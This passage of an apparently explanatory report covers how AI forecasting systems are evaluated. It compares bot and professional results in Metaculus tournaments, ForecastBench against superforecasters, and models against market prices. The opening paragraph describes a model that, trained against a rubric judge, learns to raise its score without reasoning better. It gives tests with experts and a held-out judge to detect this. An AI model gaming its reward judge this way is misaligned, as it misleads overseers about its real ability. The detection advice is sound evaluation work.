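A rubric that passes these tests can still fail once a model trains against it. Researchers should repeat the tests on traces from several points in training, with experts and a second judge not used in the reward. If the training judge's average score rises from 0.7 to 0.9 while the experts see no improvement and the forecasts get no better, the model has probably learned to raise its score without reasoning better.

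Something similar happened when Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the human crowd's. The new prompt beat the old one by that measure, but in a live tournament it earned 2.76 points per question and the old one earned 4.71. One possible reason is that some of the crowd forecasts were out of date.

### What live benchmarks show

The best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters on live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Professionals still took six of the top ten places in the individual ranking, including the first four. In the second quarter of 2025, the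 professional team had led by 20 points.

In the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points over 99 shared questions. Such a close result doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because the 95% interval Metaculus gives runs from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so copying can't explain the result.

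ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. According to the institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters and the newest models answered entirely different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

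Markets remain harder to beat. All 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* and every model in *ForecastGym* did worse than the market price. In *Forecast-Dojo*, the market scored 0.498 and the best model 0.546 (lower is better). Both benchmarks withhold the price from the models. ForecastBench includes a recent price in its prompts, yet Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and their leads over the market would have been significant if Dominus had tested only those two.

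A model may rank high on ForecastBench's market questions largely because it sees the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 points, the benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related point about GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison. Dominus cautions that a forecast can be close to the price without being copied from it.

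Rankings also compare whole systems, which may do well because they search better or average many forecasts. When Tao and colleagues examined the cases where models trailed the market most, missed public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. A system could therefore climb the ranking by searching more widely, without reasoning any better. GreeneiBot2, the winner of Metaculus's spring tournament, runs several research processes in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus doesn't credit its success to any one of these parts, and finding out which matter would require changing them one at a time on the same questions.
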